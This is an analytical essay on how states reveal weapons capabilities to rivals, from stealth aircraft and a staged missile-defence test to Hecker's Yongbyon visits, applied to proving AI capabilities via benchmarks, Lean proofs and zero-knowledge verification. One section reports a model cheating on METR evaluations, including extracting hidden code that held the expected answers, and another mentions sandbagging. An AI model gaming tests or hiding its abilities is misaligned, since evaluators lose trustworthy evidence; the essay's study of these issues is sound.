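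The programme was never completely secret. In June 1975, within a year of the first concept studies, the magazine *Aviation Week* reported that the Pentagon was paying for designs of an aircraft that could evade radar. Later articles covered the competition between Lockheed and Northrop, Lockheed's contract and the first test flights, but gave little technical detail. From 1977, Lockheed's test aircraft flew against various radars, including real Soviet equipment, and proved almost undetectable.

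On 22 August 1980 Harold Brown, the defence secretary, announced that the United States was developing a technology that "alters the military balance significantly". He did not reveal that Lockheed was already working on the aircraft that became the F-117. The announcement shocked the programme's managers. It came during a presidential election campaign, and Republicans accused the Carter administration of revealing a military secret to win votes. Mahnken writes that Brown acted partly to deflect criticism of Carter's decision to cancel the B-1 bomber, and partly because the aircraft was about two years from deployment and would soon need a budget too large to hide.

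The F-117 first flew in 1981 and entered service in October 1983 at a remote base in Nevada. In 1986 the Air Force nearly used it against Libya, but Defence Secretary Caspar Weinberger did not want to reveal that it existed. The Pentagon acknowledged it on 10 November 1988 and released only one blurred photograph. The Reagan administration had waited until just after that year's election, having accused its predecessor of playing politics with the secret.

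Twelve days later, the Air Force displayed the much larger B-2 bomber but kept the guests in front of it, where they could not see the exhausts or the shape of the rear edge. Both affect how easily an enemy can detect the aircraft. But nobody had closed the airspace, and *Aviation Week* sent a photographer over the ceremony in a light aircraft. His pictures showed the shape of the rear edge.

Soviet leaders already knew before the ceremony that stealth was real. Mahnken reports that the CIA thought the Soviets understood the American programmes well. In 1981 the FBI discovered that an engineer had sold them information about the B-2's radar, and in 1984 it arrested another for trying to sell B-2 secrets. Some of the theory behind stealth came from a Soviet physicist, Pyotr Ufimtsev, who in 1962 had published his work on how edges scatter radio waves.

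The Soviet Union still had difficulty responding. American intelligence estimated in 1985 that Soviet air defences would remain vulnerable to stealth aircraft for at least a decade, because of limited sensors and computers, the enormous investment in existing defences and the long Soviet development cycle. The United States had unusually good information about this because Adolf Tolkachev, a radar designer in Moscow, spied for it from 1977 to 1985. American officials therefore had fairly strong reasons to think that disclosure would not soon make the aircraft useless.

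### Revealing a weapon to make a rival spend

For Mahnken, provoking countermeasures can be the purpose of disclosure, since a rival that spends heavily on air defence has less money for offensive weapons. He proposes five considerations for choosing what to reveal:

- how much the rival thinks the capability changes the military balance
- how the rival's bureaucracy is likely to react
- how quickly the rival could counter it
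- how much effort countering it would take
- how easily the state that reveals it could move on to something better

Green and Long's theory already covers the rival's ability to respond, and Mahnken adds that a slow and expensive response can be worth provoking. He also suggests revealing things of little further use, such as an ageing system or an unsuccessful project. The Soviet Union built the MiG-25 interceptor and the SA-5 missile in response to fast, high-flying American aircraft, most of which never entered service. Neither weapon was well suited to stopping the low-flying bombers the United States actually used.

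That example shows that a rival can waste money in this way, but not that the United States planned it. The evidence that revealing stealth imposed large costs is also weak. Mahnken (2021), a shorter article with the same title as his longer study, describes the unveilings of the F-117 and B-2 as part of a decades-long effort to burden the Soviet Union. Some strategists did defend the aircraft programmes as a way to do this. But the longer study attributes the timing of Brown's announcement and the F-117's unveiling mainly to elections and budgets.

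The study gives two figures for Soviet costs. The first is that, after the F-117 was deployed, the Soviet military increased its air-defence budget by 8 per cent a year. Mahnken takes this from a single page of Peter Westwick's history of stealth. If the increase began soon after 1983, it can't measure the effect of the 1988 unveiling. The increase could reflect Brown's announcement, but also press reports, espionage, cruise missiles or the revived B-1. The second figure comes from Weinberger, who said in 1987 that the American ability to penetrate Soviet airspace had forced Moscow to spend the equivalent of over 120 billion dollars on strategic air defence. His figure covers American bombers in general, and the Soviet Union had been spending around 15 per cent of its military budget on air defence long before anyone built a stealth aircraft.

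Even if the strategy did work against the Soviet Union, it may not work against a richer rival. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new round of competition costs the United States 3 billion dollars and its rival 2 billion. The rival gives up a larger share of its income if the American economy is twice the size of its own, but the United States gives up the larger share if the two economies are equal. Mahnken makes the same point about China and concludes that the balance of costs would have to favour the United States, perhaps greatly.

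### The missile-defence test of 1984

The US Army's Homing Overlay Experiment tried to show that an interceptor could be accurate enough to destroy a nuclear missile by crashing into it. In each of four tests, the army launched a mock warhead from California towards Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific and fired an interceptor from the atoll to meet it. The interceptor used an infrared sensor to detect the target's heat, then opened a set of metal spokes about four metres across to improve its chance of a hit. The first three attempts failed, but the fourth succeeded on 10 June 1984. The Eagle's *The Homing Overlay Experiment* (2007), an army history, gives the combined speed as more than four miles per second.

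Nine years later the *New York Times* reported that the successful test had been a fraud. The Los Angeles Times' summary of the story, *Congress, Soviets Fooled on 'Star Wars,' Paper Says*, said that four former officials described a programme to feed the Soviet Union "half-truths and lies" about American missile defence. The false information also reached Congress. The main technical allegation was that the target carried a radio beacon that guided the interceptor to it. According to a source cited by The Independent, managers were desperate for a hit because a miss would lose them hundreds of millions of dollars. Aviation Week (1993) reported that army officials denied rigging the test but admitted that some of their actions could be misinterpreted.

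GAO's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1994), a report by Congress's audit agency, found that the Pentagon had planned a deception for the first two tests, in which a near miss would be made to look like a hit. Mahnken explains that the test's directors would have blown up the target if the interceptor had come close enough, but it missed too widely. GAO found that the Pentagon dropped the plan before the third test and that the hit in the fourth was genuine. The interceptor steered itself with its infrared sensor, and the collision destroyed the target. The target carried a beacon, but The Eagle quotes the investigators as saying that it helped people on the ground track the target and that the interceptor had no receiver for it.

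But the army had made the target easier for the infrared sensor to see, and the Pentagon had not told Congress. GAO considered the change reasonable, given doubts about the sensor, and concluded that the Pentagon had not misrepresented the result. A sceptic could still object that an enemy would not make its warheads easier to find. The test was good evidence that an interceptor could hit a target in space, but weaker evidence that one could stop a Soviet attack.

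It is unclear what Moscow believed about the test. The former officials claimed that the deception helped persuade it to spend tens of billions of dollars, but they were anonymous, and the newspaper summary gives no accounting for the figure. The Soviet reactions that Mahnken quotes were to the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's much larger plan for a missile shield, not to this experiment.

If a rival suspects that a test could be faked, even an honest success is less convincing. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that an interceptor works. A working one hits its target 80 per cent of the time, and a poor one 5 per cent. If the rival trusts the test, a reported hit raises its estimate to 94 per cent. Now suppose it thinks the state would fake a hit after half of all misses. A working interceptor would then appear to succeed 90 per cent of the time and a poor one about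 53 per cent, so the same report would raise the estimate only to 63 per cent.

The Soviet air force had used a similar trick in 1955, when it staged a flyover to make its small fleet of M-4 bombers look much larger. Such a trick can work once, but exposure also damages later claims. According to Mahnken, the Pentagon ended its deception programme partly because the Soviet Union might discover the bluff and lose respect for American technology. The programme had also become hard to manage as the missile-defence effort grew.

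The main weakness of the American test as a signal was that the army chose the target, the timing and the conditions, and then announced the result itself. A rival has more reason to believe a display if its own expert can choose what to inspect.

### North Korea's expert guest

In December 2002 North Korea expelled the international inspectors from its Yongbyon nuclear complex. It later announced that it had extracted plutonium from 8,000 spent fuel rods that the inspectors had kept under seal. In January 2004 it let a small, unofficial American delegation visit the complex. The delegation included Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. North Korean officials told the group that his inclusion was especially important because he could take an objective look.

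In his Senate testimony, *Visit to the Yongbyon Nuclear Scientific Research Center in North Korea*, Hecker (2004) suggested that North Korea invited him because it feared that the United States did not believe its claims. But Vice Minister Kim Gye Gwan also said he worried that if the visitors reported that North Korea had nuclear weapons, the United States might use this as a reason to attack.

The hosts took Hecker to the pool that had held the spent fuel. Many of the steel canisters were missing or open, but some were still closed. When he said the closed ones concerned him, the hosts let him choose one at random, and workers opened it under water. It was empty. Checking one canister could not prove much about the others, but the hosts did not know in advance which one he would choose. If half the closed canisters had still contained fuel, he would have had an even chance of finding some.

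At the end of the tour, Hecker's hosts brought out two glass jars, one of which they said contained 150 grams of a plutonium compound and the other 200 grams of plutonium metal. Hecker held the jar of metal in a gloved hand. It was fairly heavy and slightly warm, as plutonium would be, since it gives off heat as it decays. But Kerr, writing for the Arms Control Association, notes that Hecker lacked the instruments to verify what it was.

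Hecker returned on 12 November 2010 with two Stanford colleagues. Kim had denied having any programme, equipment or expertise for enriching uranium during the 2004 visit, according to Hecker's slides, *Visit to DPRK Yongbyon Nuclear Complex* (2004). This time, the hosts showed Hecker two long halls of centrifuges, spinning machines that enrich uranium for power stations or bombs, from an observation window above. Arms Control Association's *N. Korea Reveals Uranium-Enrichment Plant* (2010) reports that he had expected a couple of dozen and found it "just stunning" to see hundreds and hundreds.

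*A Return Trip to North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Complex* (Hecker, 2010) reports that North Korean engineers showed Hecker their centrifuge plant reluctantly, on orders from their superiors. They hurried him along and volunteered no information. They refused to give the centrifuges' dimensions, saying the United States would not release such information either. When Hecker raised the danger that the plant could make bomb fuel, an official replied that anyone could see from the control-room monitors that it was set up for reactor fuel. But the hosts had moved Hecker past those monitors too quickly for him to tell what the numbers meant.

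The table compares some of the claims with what he was able to establish.

| North Korean claim | What Hecker could confirm | What he could not confirm |
|---|---|---|
| The small reactor was running (2004) | The control-room displays and steam from the cooling tower agreed with this | How well it had run over the previous year |
| The spent fuel was gone from the pool (2004) | Many canisters were open or missing, and the one he chose was empty | That North Korea had not moved the rods to another store |
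| A laboratory had extracted the plutonium (2004) | It had suitable equipment and competent staff | That it had operated in the first half of 2003 |
| 2,000 centrifuges were enriching uranium (2010) | There were more than a thousand machines, neatly connected | That they were running |
| North Korea had made all the parts itself (2010) | Nothing beyond the hosts' word | Where the rotors and bearings came from |
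| The plant made only reactor fuel (2010) | Its stated capacity suited the reactor under construction | That there was no second plant making fuel for bombs |

Hecker's expertise let him learn more than his hosts had planned to tell him. He questioned them repeatedly until they revealed the plant's total capacity, which he considered the most important detail. They also admitted that the rotors contained iron, from which he inferred that the machines were probably based on a more advanced design than the basic Pakistani model. He could then list materials that North Korea would need to build more, including special steel, magnets and bearings. A government that wanted to slow the programme could use that list to decide which exports to block.

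The same expertise kept him from claiming too much. In 2004 he told his hosts that a nuclear deterrent had three elements, of which making plutonium metal was only one, and that he doubted they had all three (RFE/RL, 2004). His visit gave him no basis for concluding that North Korea could build a bomb or fit one to a missile. But he also warned that it would be foolish to assume the country could not make nuclear weapons (Nautilus Institute).

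Hecker's findings reached US policymakers quickly. In his opening statement at the *Hearing on North Korea*, Senate committee chairman Lugar (2004) said that Hecker had already briefed senators in private and officials in several agencies. Hecker and a colleague briefed Secretary of State Hillary Clinton within two weeks of the 2010 visit, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Hinge Points*.

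North Korea's gains are harder to identify. Six-nation talks on its programme resumed in February 2004, but diplomats had been working towards them before the visit. A nuclear test in October 2006 was far stronger evidence than the jar that North Korea could build a device. In February 2012 it agreed to suspend enrichment at Yongbyon as part of a deal that included American food aid, but the deal collapsed within weeks. Showing Hecker the plant may have made the suspension more valuable to Washington. But it also revealed that North Korea's earlier denials had been false and that it could build a large plant undetected at a closely watched site. Afterwards, Hecker worried most that another might exist elsewhere.

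### What the cases share

In each case the state tried to show what a weapon could do without showing how to make it. This was easiest for the atomic bomb, since an explosion seen from miles away reveals little about the device. It was harder for the B-2, whose shape was part of the secret, and for the centrifuges, whose size and materials pointed to a particular design. An AI model is more like the B-2 than the bomb, because a rival can use the model's outputs to train its own, a technique called distillation.

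The rivals gave the most weight to evidence from people they already trusted. Stalin learned far more from Fuchs than from Truman, and Washington took Hecker seriously because he had run Los Alamos. The Homing Overlay Experiment had no such witness. An expert guest is most useful if he can choose some of what he inspects, as Hecker did with the canister, and has the time and instruments to check it. He will also notice things his hosts did not mean to reveal.

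States often waited to show a weapon until it was well advanced. The F-117 had been in service for five years before the Pentagon acknowledged it, and Hecker saw the centrifuge halls only days after their reported completion. By then a rival could no longer prevent the weapon from being built, and the owner had usually gained some experience that outsiders lacked. But Brown announced stealth before the F-117 had flown, and the United States used the atomic bomb only three weeks after first testing it.

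The most important feature these cases share may be that the weapons were hard to build even for someone who understood the designs. A Soviet engineer with the plans for a plutonium bomb still needed a reactor, and one who had read about stealth still needed new measuring equipment and factories. A rival that obtains a leaked AI training method can face similar problems, but one that steals a model's weights avoids most of them.

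None of the displays clearly won a major concession, although if one deterred an attack, there would be little evidence of it. The examples are also a biased sample, because successful private displays might never become public. They are better evidence of what rivals can learn from a display than of what the state making it can gain.

The timing would have to change for AI. Stealth remained valuable for years after its disclosure, whereas rivals have been matching published AI models within months. A government that waited five years to reveal a model would probably be showing something its rival already had. It could instead reveal the model when a better one was nearly ready. That would meet Mahnken's condition that the owner be able to move on, and any leak about the older model would do less harm.

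## How far do benchmarks and demonstrations convince a rival?

A test score is usually the first evidence that anyone outside a company sees of a new AI model. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A single percentage reveals almost nothing about how the model works, so a state could publish one and give away very little. But a sceptical rival can't tell from the percentage alone whether the score was obtained fairly, how much the result cost or what else the model could do.

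### Leaked questions and faulty tests

A model that has seen a benchmark's questions during training may remember the answers rather than work them out. Suppose a test has 100 questions and the training data included 40 of them with their answers. A model that remembers those 40 answers and can solve half of the other 60 questions will score 70 per cent. A better model that has seen none of the questions but can solve 70 of them will get the same score.

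OpenAI found this problem in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software faults that developers used to compare their models' programming. In an audit published in February 2026, it reported that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. It also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 per cent of them (about 82, or 16 per cent of the whole set) had faulty test cases that rejected correct solutions. Because leaks raise scores and faulty test cases lower them, a rival can't correct a published score just by lowering it.

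Keeping a benchmark's questions secret helps, but then the rival has to trust whoever keeps them. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* reports that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath, a supposedly independent mathematics benchmark, and that this became public only after the company's record result on it. A score also describes only one version of a model, which may not be the version its owner would use in a conflict. The finished version of OpenAI's o3, for example, did worse on the ARC-AGI benchmark than a preview version had.

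### One model, two scores

In September 2026, ARC Prize, the organisation that runs ARC-AGI, published two very different ARC-AGI-3 scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day. The test puts a model into unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so the model has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. People can solve all the games.

A model plays a game through software called a harness, which shows it the state of the game and passes on its moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two harnesses, the standard one and the provider adapter. With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The provider adapter uses features OpenAI designed for its own models to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condense long histories. The table shows the results and cost of each run at three levels of reasoning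 effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |

The higher score is the better guide to what the United States could do with Astra, because the owner would use its best software. A rival that wants to know how fast American models are improving should instead compare scores from the same harness. Many reports set Astra's 99.9 per cent against the 7.8 per cent that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored with the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrects this mistake in TNW's own coverage and gives 62.7 against 7.8 per cent as the fair comparison.

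ARC Prize publishes what each run cost, but developers often reveal less. In August 2026, OpenAI claimed that it had spent less than $2,000 on each of ten difficult mathematical problems its model solved. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them. If one attempt in ten succeeded, the true cost per solution would be nearer $20,000. A rival needs to know this cost to judge how often the owner could repeat the feat.

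### When the model cheats

A model can also get a high score by breaking the rules. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a person would take, that a model completes in half of its attempts. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR used over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested the same way. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate therefore depended on how it counted the cheating.

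| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considered none of these figures robust. It concluded that the model was probably not far ahead of its competitors, but based this on the long-term trend and on other scores that OpenAI had shared. A foreign government would have even less evidence. It might reasonably pay more attention to the cheating, since a model that finds a hidden answer shows some of the skill that hacking requires.

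### From the test to the target

Even a fair score comes from conditions simpler than war. ARC Prize points out that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike the real world. AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders. Small differences like these compound when an operation has many steps. If a model succeeds at each step of an eight-step attack 90 per cent of the time in a test, it will complete the whole attack 43 per cent of the time. If a live defender reduces its success at each step to 80 per cent, the figure falls to 17 per cent.

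A genuine success on a test proves to a rival that a model has at least that much ability, but a failure doesn't set an upper limit, because the tester may not have drawn out the model's best performance or the developer may be hiding it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had solved any level beyond the first. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six once OpenAI enabled settings that preserved its reasoning and condensed its history. A developer that wanted to conceal a model's strength could leave such settings off, or train the model to fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

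### Results that anyone can check

A rival doesn't have to trust the tester if it can check the model's work itself. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, quickly replied that the model had only found existing solutions that Bloom had missed. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the researchers admitted their mistake. Outsiders could disprove the claim because they could look up the papers.

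On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. They cover 372 groups of related results, including solutions to many problems that experts had failed to solve for decades. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* explains that many of the proofs also exist in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. A foreign government can run that check on its own machines. It learns the mathematics, but almost nothing about how OpenAI trained the model.

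At first only 127 of the solved problems had a Lean proof, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). In late November Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42 per cent of the main results had one. Writing these proofs can be a large project. Epoch AI cites an earlier OpenAI result whose proof ran to 18 pages in ordinary language and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

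Human readers have to check the rest of the collection, and they soon found it less reliable. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes a sign error that invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI revised fourteen more, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

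A Lean check also certifies only the statement written in the code, which may differ from the one announced. In September OpenAI claimed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the motion of fluids. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof did not match the accompanying paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen still thinks the code contains a solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

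There was a similar dispute over Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof that the theory exists mathematically, but gave the 1,147-page manuscript only to a committee of five physicists. When the committee released the Lean code, a critic argued in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that it proved only a weak form of existence, which the official description of the problem excludes. The committee released the manuscript about a month after the announcement, according to *The Shepherds Release the Flock*. A rival with good mathematicians could settle such a dispute by reading the formal statement, but only if the developer shared the code.

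### What a correct proof leaves out

A correct proof doesn't show how much people helped. OpenAI told *Scientific American* that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes Sutherland's view that such claims remain unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the results. OpenAI did not publish the prompts, and it summarised the model's reasoning for only ten groups of results. It also acknowledged exceptions to its usual procedure. In one, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, people edited the write-up of a result about the Riemann zeta function.

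The size of the release is some evidence against heavy human help. OpenAI would have needed a large team of excellent mathematicians to solve hundreds of old problems in a few weeks, and would have had to keep the team secret. Human help is harder to rule out for a single result. Two mathematicians who had been working on Navier–Stokes alleged that OpenAI had used their ideas, which the company denied.

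The cost is also uncertain. OpenAI estimates that the average result took as much computing as three hours of reasoning by ChatGPT Pro, its premium service, but has not given figures for individual problems. Some may have taken far more than the average. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that OpenAI spent millions of dollars on computing for Navier–Stokes and the other problems that carry a million-dollar prize.

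OpenAI disclosed that it gave the model about 4,000 problems, so the 372 groups of results correspond to roughly 9 per cent of them. It has not published which ones the model failed to solve. In mathematics a low success rate does little harm, because the developer can discard the failures. If a model succeeds in one attempt out of ten, ten independent attempts give a 65 per cent chance of at least one success, but an attacker whose first failure alerts the defender has only a 10 per cent chance.

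A rival gets a better idea of the failure rate if outsiders choose the problems in advance. In February 2026 experts did this for First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes running an internal model on all ten and sharing the attempts. OpenAI could not pick only the problems that suited its model, just as Hecker's hosts at Yongbyon did not choose the canister.

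Mathematics is an unusually good subject for such a display because the state loses little by publishing a proof, which isn't true of publishing a working attack on a computer network. The 722 manuscripts are strong evidence of general reasoning ability, but they don't show a rival much about whether the model has a particular military ability, such as disabling its air defences.

### Outside testers

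Someone with access to the model could fill some of these gaps, but access usually comes with conditions. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its report before publication. METR understood this review to be a check for confidential material and didn't change its conclusions because of it. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on private information, so METR warned the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

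In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, committed the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it, and Sam Altman made the same pledge for OpenAI. With the company's permission, such evaluators could see the failed attempts, computing bills and staff work behind a result. But they would also see training methods, so neither company is likely to give a Chinese official that access. Amodei proposed the arrangement as part of a plan to slow AI development, not to convince foreign governments of American strength.

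Governments also run their own tests. AISI tests models, often before release, for skills such as hacking and for knowledge that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It publishes summaries, including results for Anthropic's Mythos, but withholds sensitive details. Its American counterpart, CAISI, tests both American and Chinese models. It judged that DeepSeek V4 Pro was much further behind the leading American models than the benchmarks DeepSeek chose implied.

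### Why believe the other side's institute?

A Chinese official has good reasons to doubt that verdict. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also restricts exports of AI chips to China. CAISI's unseen tests guard against leaked questions but make the result harder for DeepSeek to check. A low score may also only mean that the testers did not know how to get the best performance from a Chinese model.

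An institute can still earn some trust abroad. Chinese engineers can repeat its public tests on any model they can download. If their results keep matching the institute's, they have more reason to believe what it reports about a model they can't use. They should also give more weight to findings unwelcome to the institute's own side, such as AISI's finding that open models, many of them Chinese, have been catching up on cyber tasks. Even so, a government might be willing to sacrifice its institute's reputation for one valuable lie in a crisis.

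The rival could instead write the tasks itself and watch the model attempt them. This would avoid the problem of leaked questions and let the rival choose tasks close to the ones it fears. But the tasks would also reveal information about the rival. If China supplied a realistic copy of an air-defence network, the United States would learn how the real one worked. China could supply a simplified copy instead, but it would then learn less about the threat.

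In September 2024 the prominent Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao and several colleagues joined Western researchers in Venice to call for ways to verify safety claims made by AI developers and potentially by other states. China's official Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 also favoured testing AI according to its level of risk, but it objected to "exclusive groups" and supported discussion of an international AI body within the United Nations framework. The international network of AI safety institutes launched in San Francisco in November 2024 did not include China, so joint tests by its members will probably do little to convince Beijing.

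These Chinese proposals concern safety rather than military strength, and neither commits China to opening its own models to foreign testers. A joint team would probably have to begin with models that anyone can download, where neither side has a secret to protect. Before either government had to reveal anything about a secret model, the two could then at least agree on which harness to use, how to count cheating and how many attempts to allow.

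## Can a capability be proven without exposing the model?

A rival has to trust whoever reports a test score unless it can check the model's work itself, which usually requires seeing that work. Cryptography can partly remove this requirement. The rival could confirm that the model had reached a certain score while the other state kept the weights secret, and perhaps the model's answers too. Arms-control researchers have worked on a similar problem with nuclear warheads.

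### Committing to a document in advance

The simplest tool is a hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a short code. A common one, SHA-256, always produces 64 letters and digits. Changing one character of the file changes the whole code, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same code. A hash commitment uses such a code to fix a document's content at a certain date without showing it:

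1. A adds a long random number to the document, computes the hash of the two together and publishes it.
2. A keeps the document and the random number secret for as long as it likes.
3. To open the commitment, A releases both. Anyone can then recompute the hash and compare.

The random number prevents guessing. If A hashed a test score between 0 and 100 by itself, B could hash all 101 possibilities and see which one matched.

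Until A opens the commitment, B can't be sure there is any document behind it, because a string of random characters would look the same. Once A opens it, B knows that A had this exact document when it made the commitment. But the document could be false, or A could have stolen it. A could also have committed to ten contradictory forecasts and opened only the one that came true, so B should insist that A eventually open every commitment it makes.

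A state can use commitments to show that it finds software flaws early. It publishes the hash of a report on a flaw, then publishes the report itself after the software's maker has released a fix, as Anthropic has done with flaws found by its Mythos model. The state gives up little by publishing the report then, because the flaw is no longer much use. After several such reports, its rival has good reason to think that it knows of other flaws. But this evidence takes months to build up, so a state can't start producing it in the middle of a crisis.

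A can also commit to a large set of records and let B choose which to examine. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes this for monitoring computing power. If 5 per cent of the records were false, B would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one by checking 60 at random.

### Comparing warheads without seeing inside

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston described a physical version in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014). Suppose a country has agreed to dismantle some warheads. An inspector wants to confirm that a sealed container holds a real one, but the country won't reveal the design. Both sides already accept one other warhead as genuine, perhaps because the inspector picked it from a deployed missile.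 The country then only has to show that the new item matches it.

A beam of neutrons passes through the item, and detectors behind it count the neutrons that get through. These counts alone would form a picture of the design, so the country loads each detector with a secret count beforehand. It chooses that count so that a genuine warhead brings the total to the number of neutrons that would arrive with nothing in the way, which is 1,000 in this invented example.

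| Detector | Secret preload | Neutrons through a genuine warhead | Total | Neutrons through a dummy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 700 | 300 | 1,000 | 500 | 1,200 |
| 2 | 350 | 650 | 1,000 | 650 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 900 | 100 | 1,000 | 400 | 1,300 |

A genuine warhead gives a reading of 1,000 at all three detectors. The inspector knew that number in advance, so he learns nothing about the design from the reading. A dummy gives the wrong total at two of the three detectors.

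The country might try to cheat by choosing preloads that suit the dummy. To prevent this, it has to prepare two sets of detectors, and the inspector randomly assigns one to the accepted warhead and the other to the new item. If the country has prepared one set for the dummy, that set has an even chance of ending up behind the real warhead and giving the wrong totals. Over five rounds with fresh detectors, a cheat would go undetected about 3 per cent of the time.

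Real neutron counts also vary by chance. A count that averages 300 typically varies by about 17, and one that averages 650 by about 25. If the preloads were exact, an inspector who repeated the measurement could use this variation to work out how many neutrons had passed through the warhead. The protocol therefore randomises the preloads, so that every total varies as much as an unobstructed count of 1,000 would.

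In 2016 Sébastien Philippe, Glaser, Goldston and a colleague demonstrated the idea in a laboratory. They distinguished arrangements of metal cubes using non-electronic detectors in which neutrons leave bubbles. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) builds on another method, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which measures how a warhead absorbs neutrons of particular energies. The inspected country puts a mask of secret composition in the beam, so the inspector can compare two items but can't infer the design of either. The paper warns that such energy measurements contain so much data that it is hard to prove they reveal nothing sensitive. Some American laboratories have instead developed information barriers, which let an instrument collect the sensitive data but keep it inside a protected system.

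Both approaches have counterparts in AI. A mathematical proof works like the preloaded detectors, because the checker never receives the secret data. A sealed computer works like the information barrier, taking in the secret data and releasing only an agreed result.

### Proving a test score

Tobin South and colleagues set out the mathematical approach in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024). A zk-SNARK is a short zero-knowledge proof that the checker can verify without exchanging messages with the prover. Adapted to two rival states, the procedure would work like this:

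1. A publishes a hash commitment to its model's weights and describes the model's architecture, meaning the arrangement of its layers.
2. B publishes the test questions and the marking rule.
3. A runs the model on every question.
4. A computes a proof that weights matching the commitment, run through the stated architecture on these questions, earn the stated score.
5. B checks the proof on its own computer, which takes far less work than running the test.

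Running a language model mostly means multiplying large tables of numbers. Many proof systems express these multiplications as equations and check random combinations of them. A false result would almost certainly fail the check, because A can't predict the combinations when it commits to its numbers. Additional random numbers hide the weights from B.

*zkLLMPoT* (2026) states the guarantee for a related measure of how well a model performs on public text. A dishonest developer has only a negligible probability of successfully swapping in other weights, changing the stated architecture or claiming a result that the committed weights don't achieve.

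Such a proof would settle several doubts about ordinary test scores. A committed to the weights before seeing B's questions, so it could not have trained the model on them. It also could not have passed hard questions to experts or left out failures. But B would still learn the model's architecture and therefore its size.

The method suits an exam with fixed questions better than a long task. When a model attacks a simulated network, each action changes the model's next input, so the proof would have to cover the network's behaviour as well as the model. It would also have to cover the harness, which can greatly change the score.

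### How large a model can a proof cover?

Producing these proofs is slow. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) measured 104 seconds for the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, to process 16 tokens on an ordinary processor. A larger version took 526 seconds. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), proving a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters takes close to 15 minutes. One step of fine-tuning (adjusting a finished model) takes about a thousand times as long to prove as to perform.

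However, proving time has fallen quickly. *Sable* (2026) compares its own proof system with the earlier zkLLM and with FlashProve, also from 2026. The table converts the paper's figures into seconds of proving time per billion parameters per thousand tokens.

| System | Model | Hides the weights? | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | Yes | 30.2 |
| *Sable* | 32 billion parameters | No | 0.48 to 0.75 |
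| FlashProve | A much larger mixture of experts | Yes | 0.56 |

A mixture of experts uses only some of its weights for each token, and FlashProve's figure includes only those weights. Part of the improvement since zkLLM comes from better chips. FlashProve's measurements used texts of only 1,024 tokens, and longer texts require more computation per token because the model relates each token to more of the others.

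*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) extended proofs to a model with 70 billion parameters by proving only a sample of its layers. If a dishonest prover altered one of 80 layers and the checker sampled eight, the change would go undetected nine times out of ten. Replacing the whole model would be far riskier, since any sampled layer could expose the swap. The 70-billion-parameter result comes from a single run.

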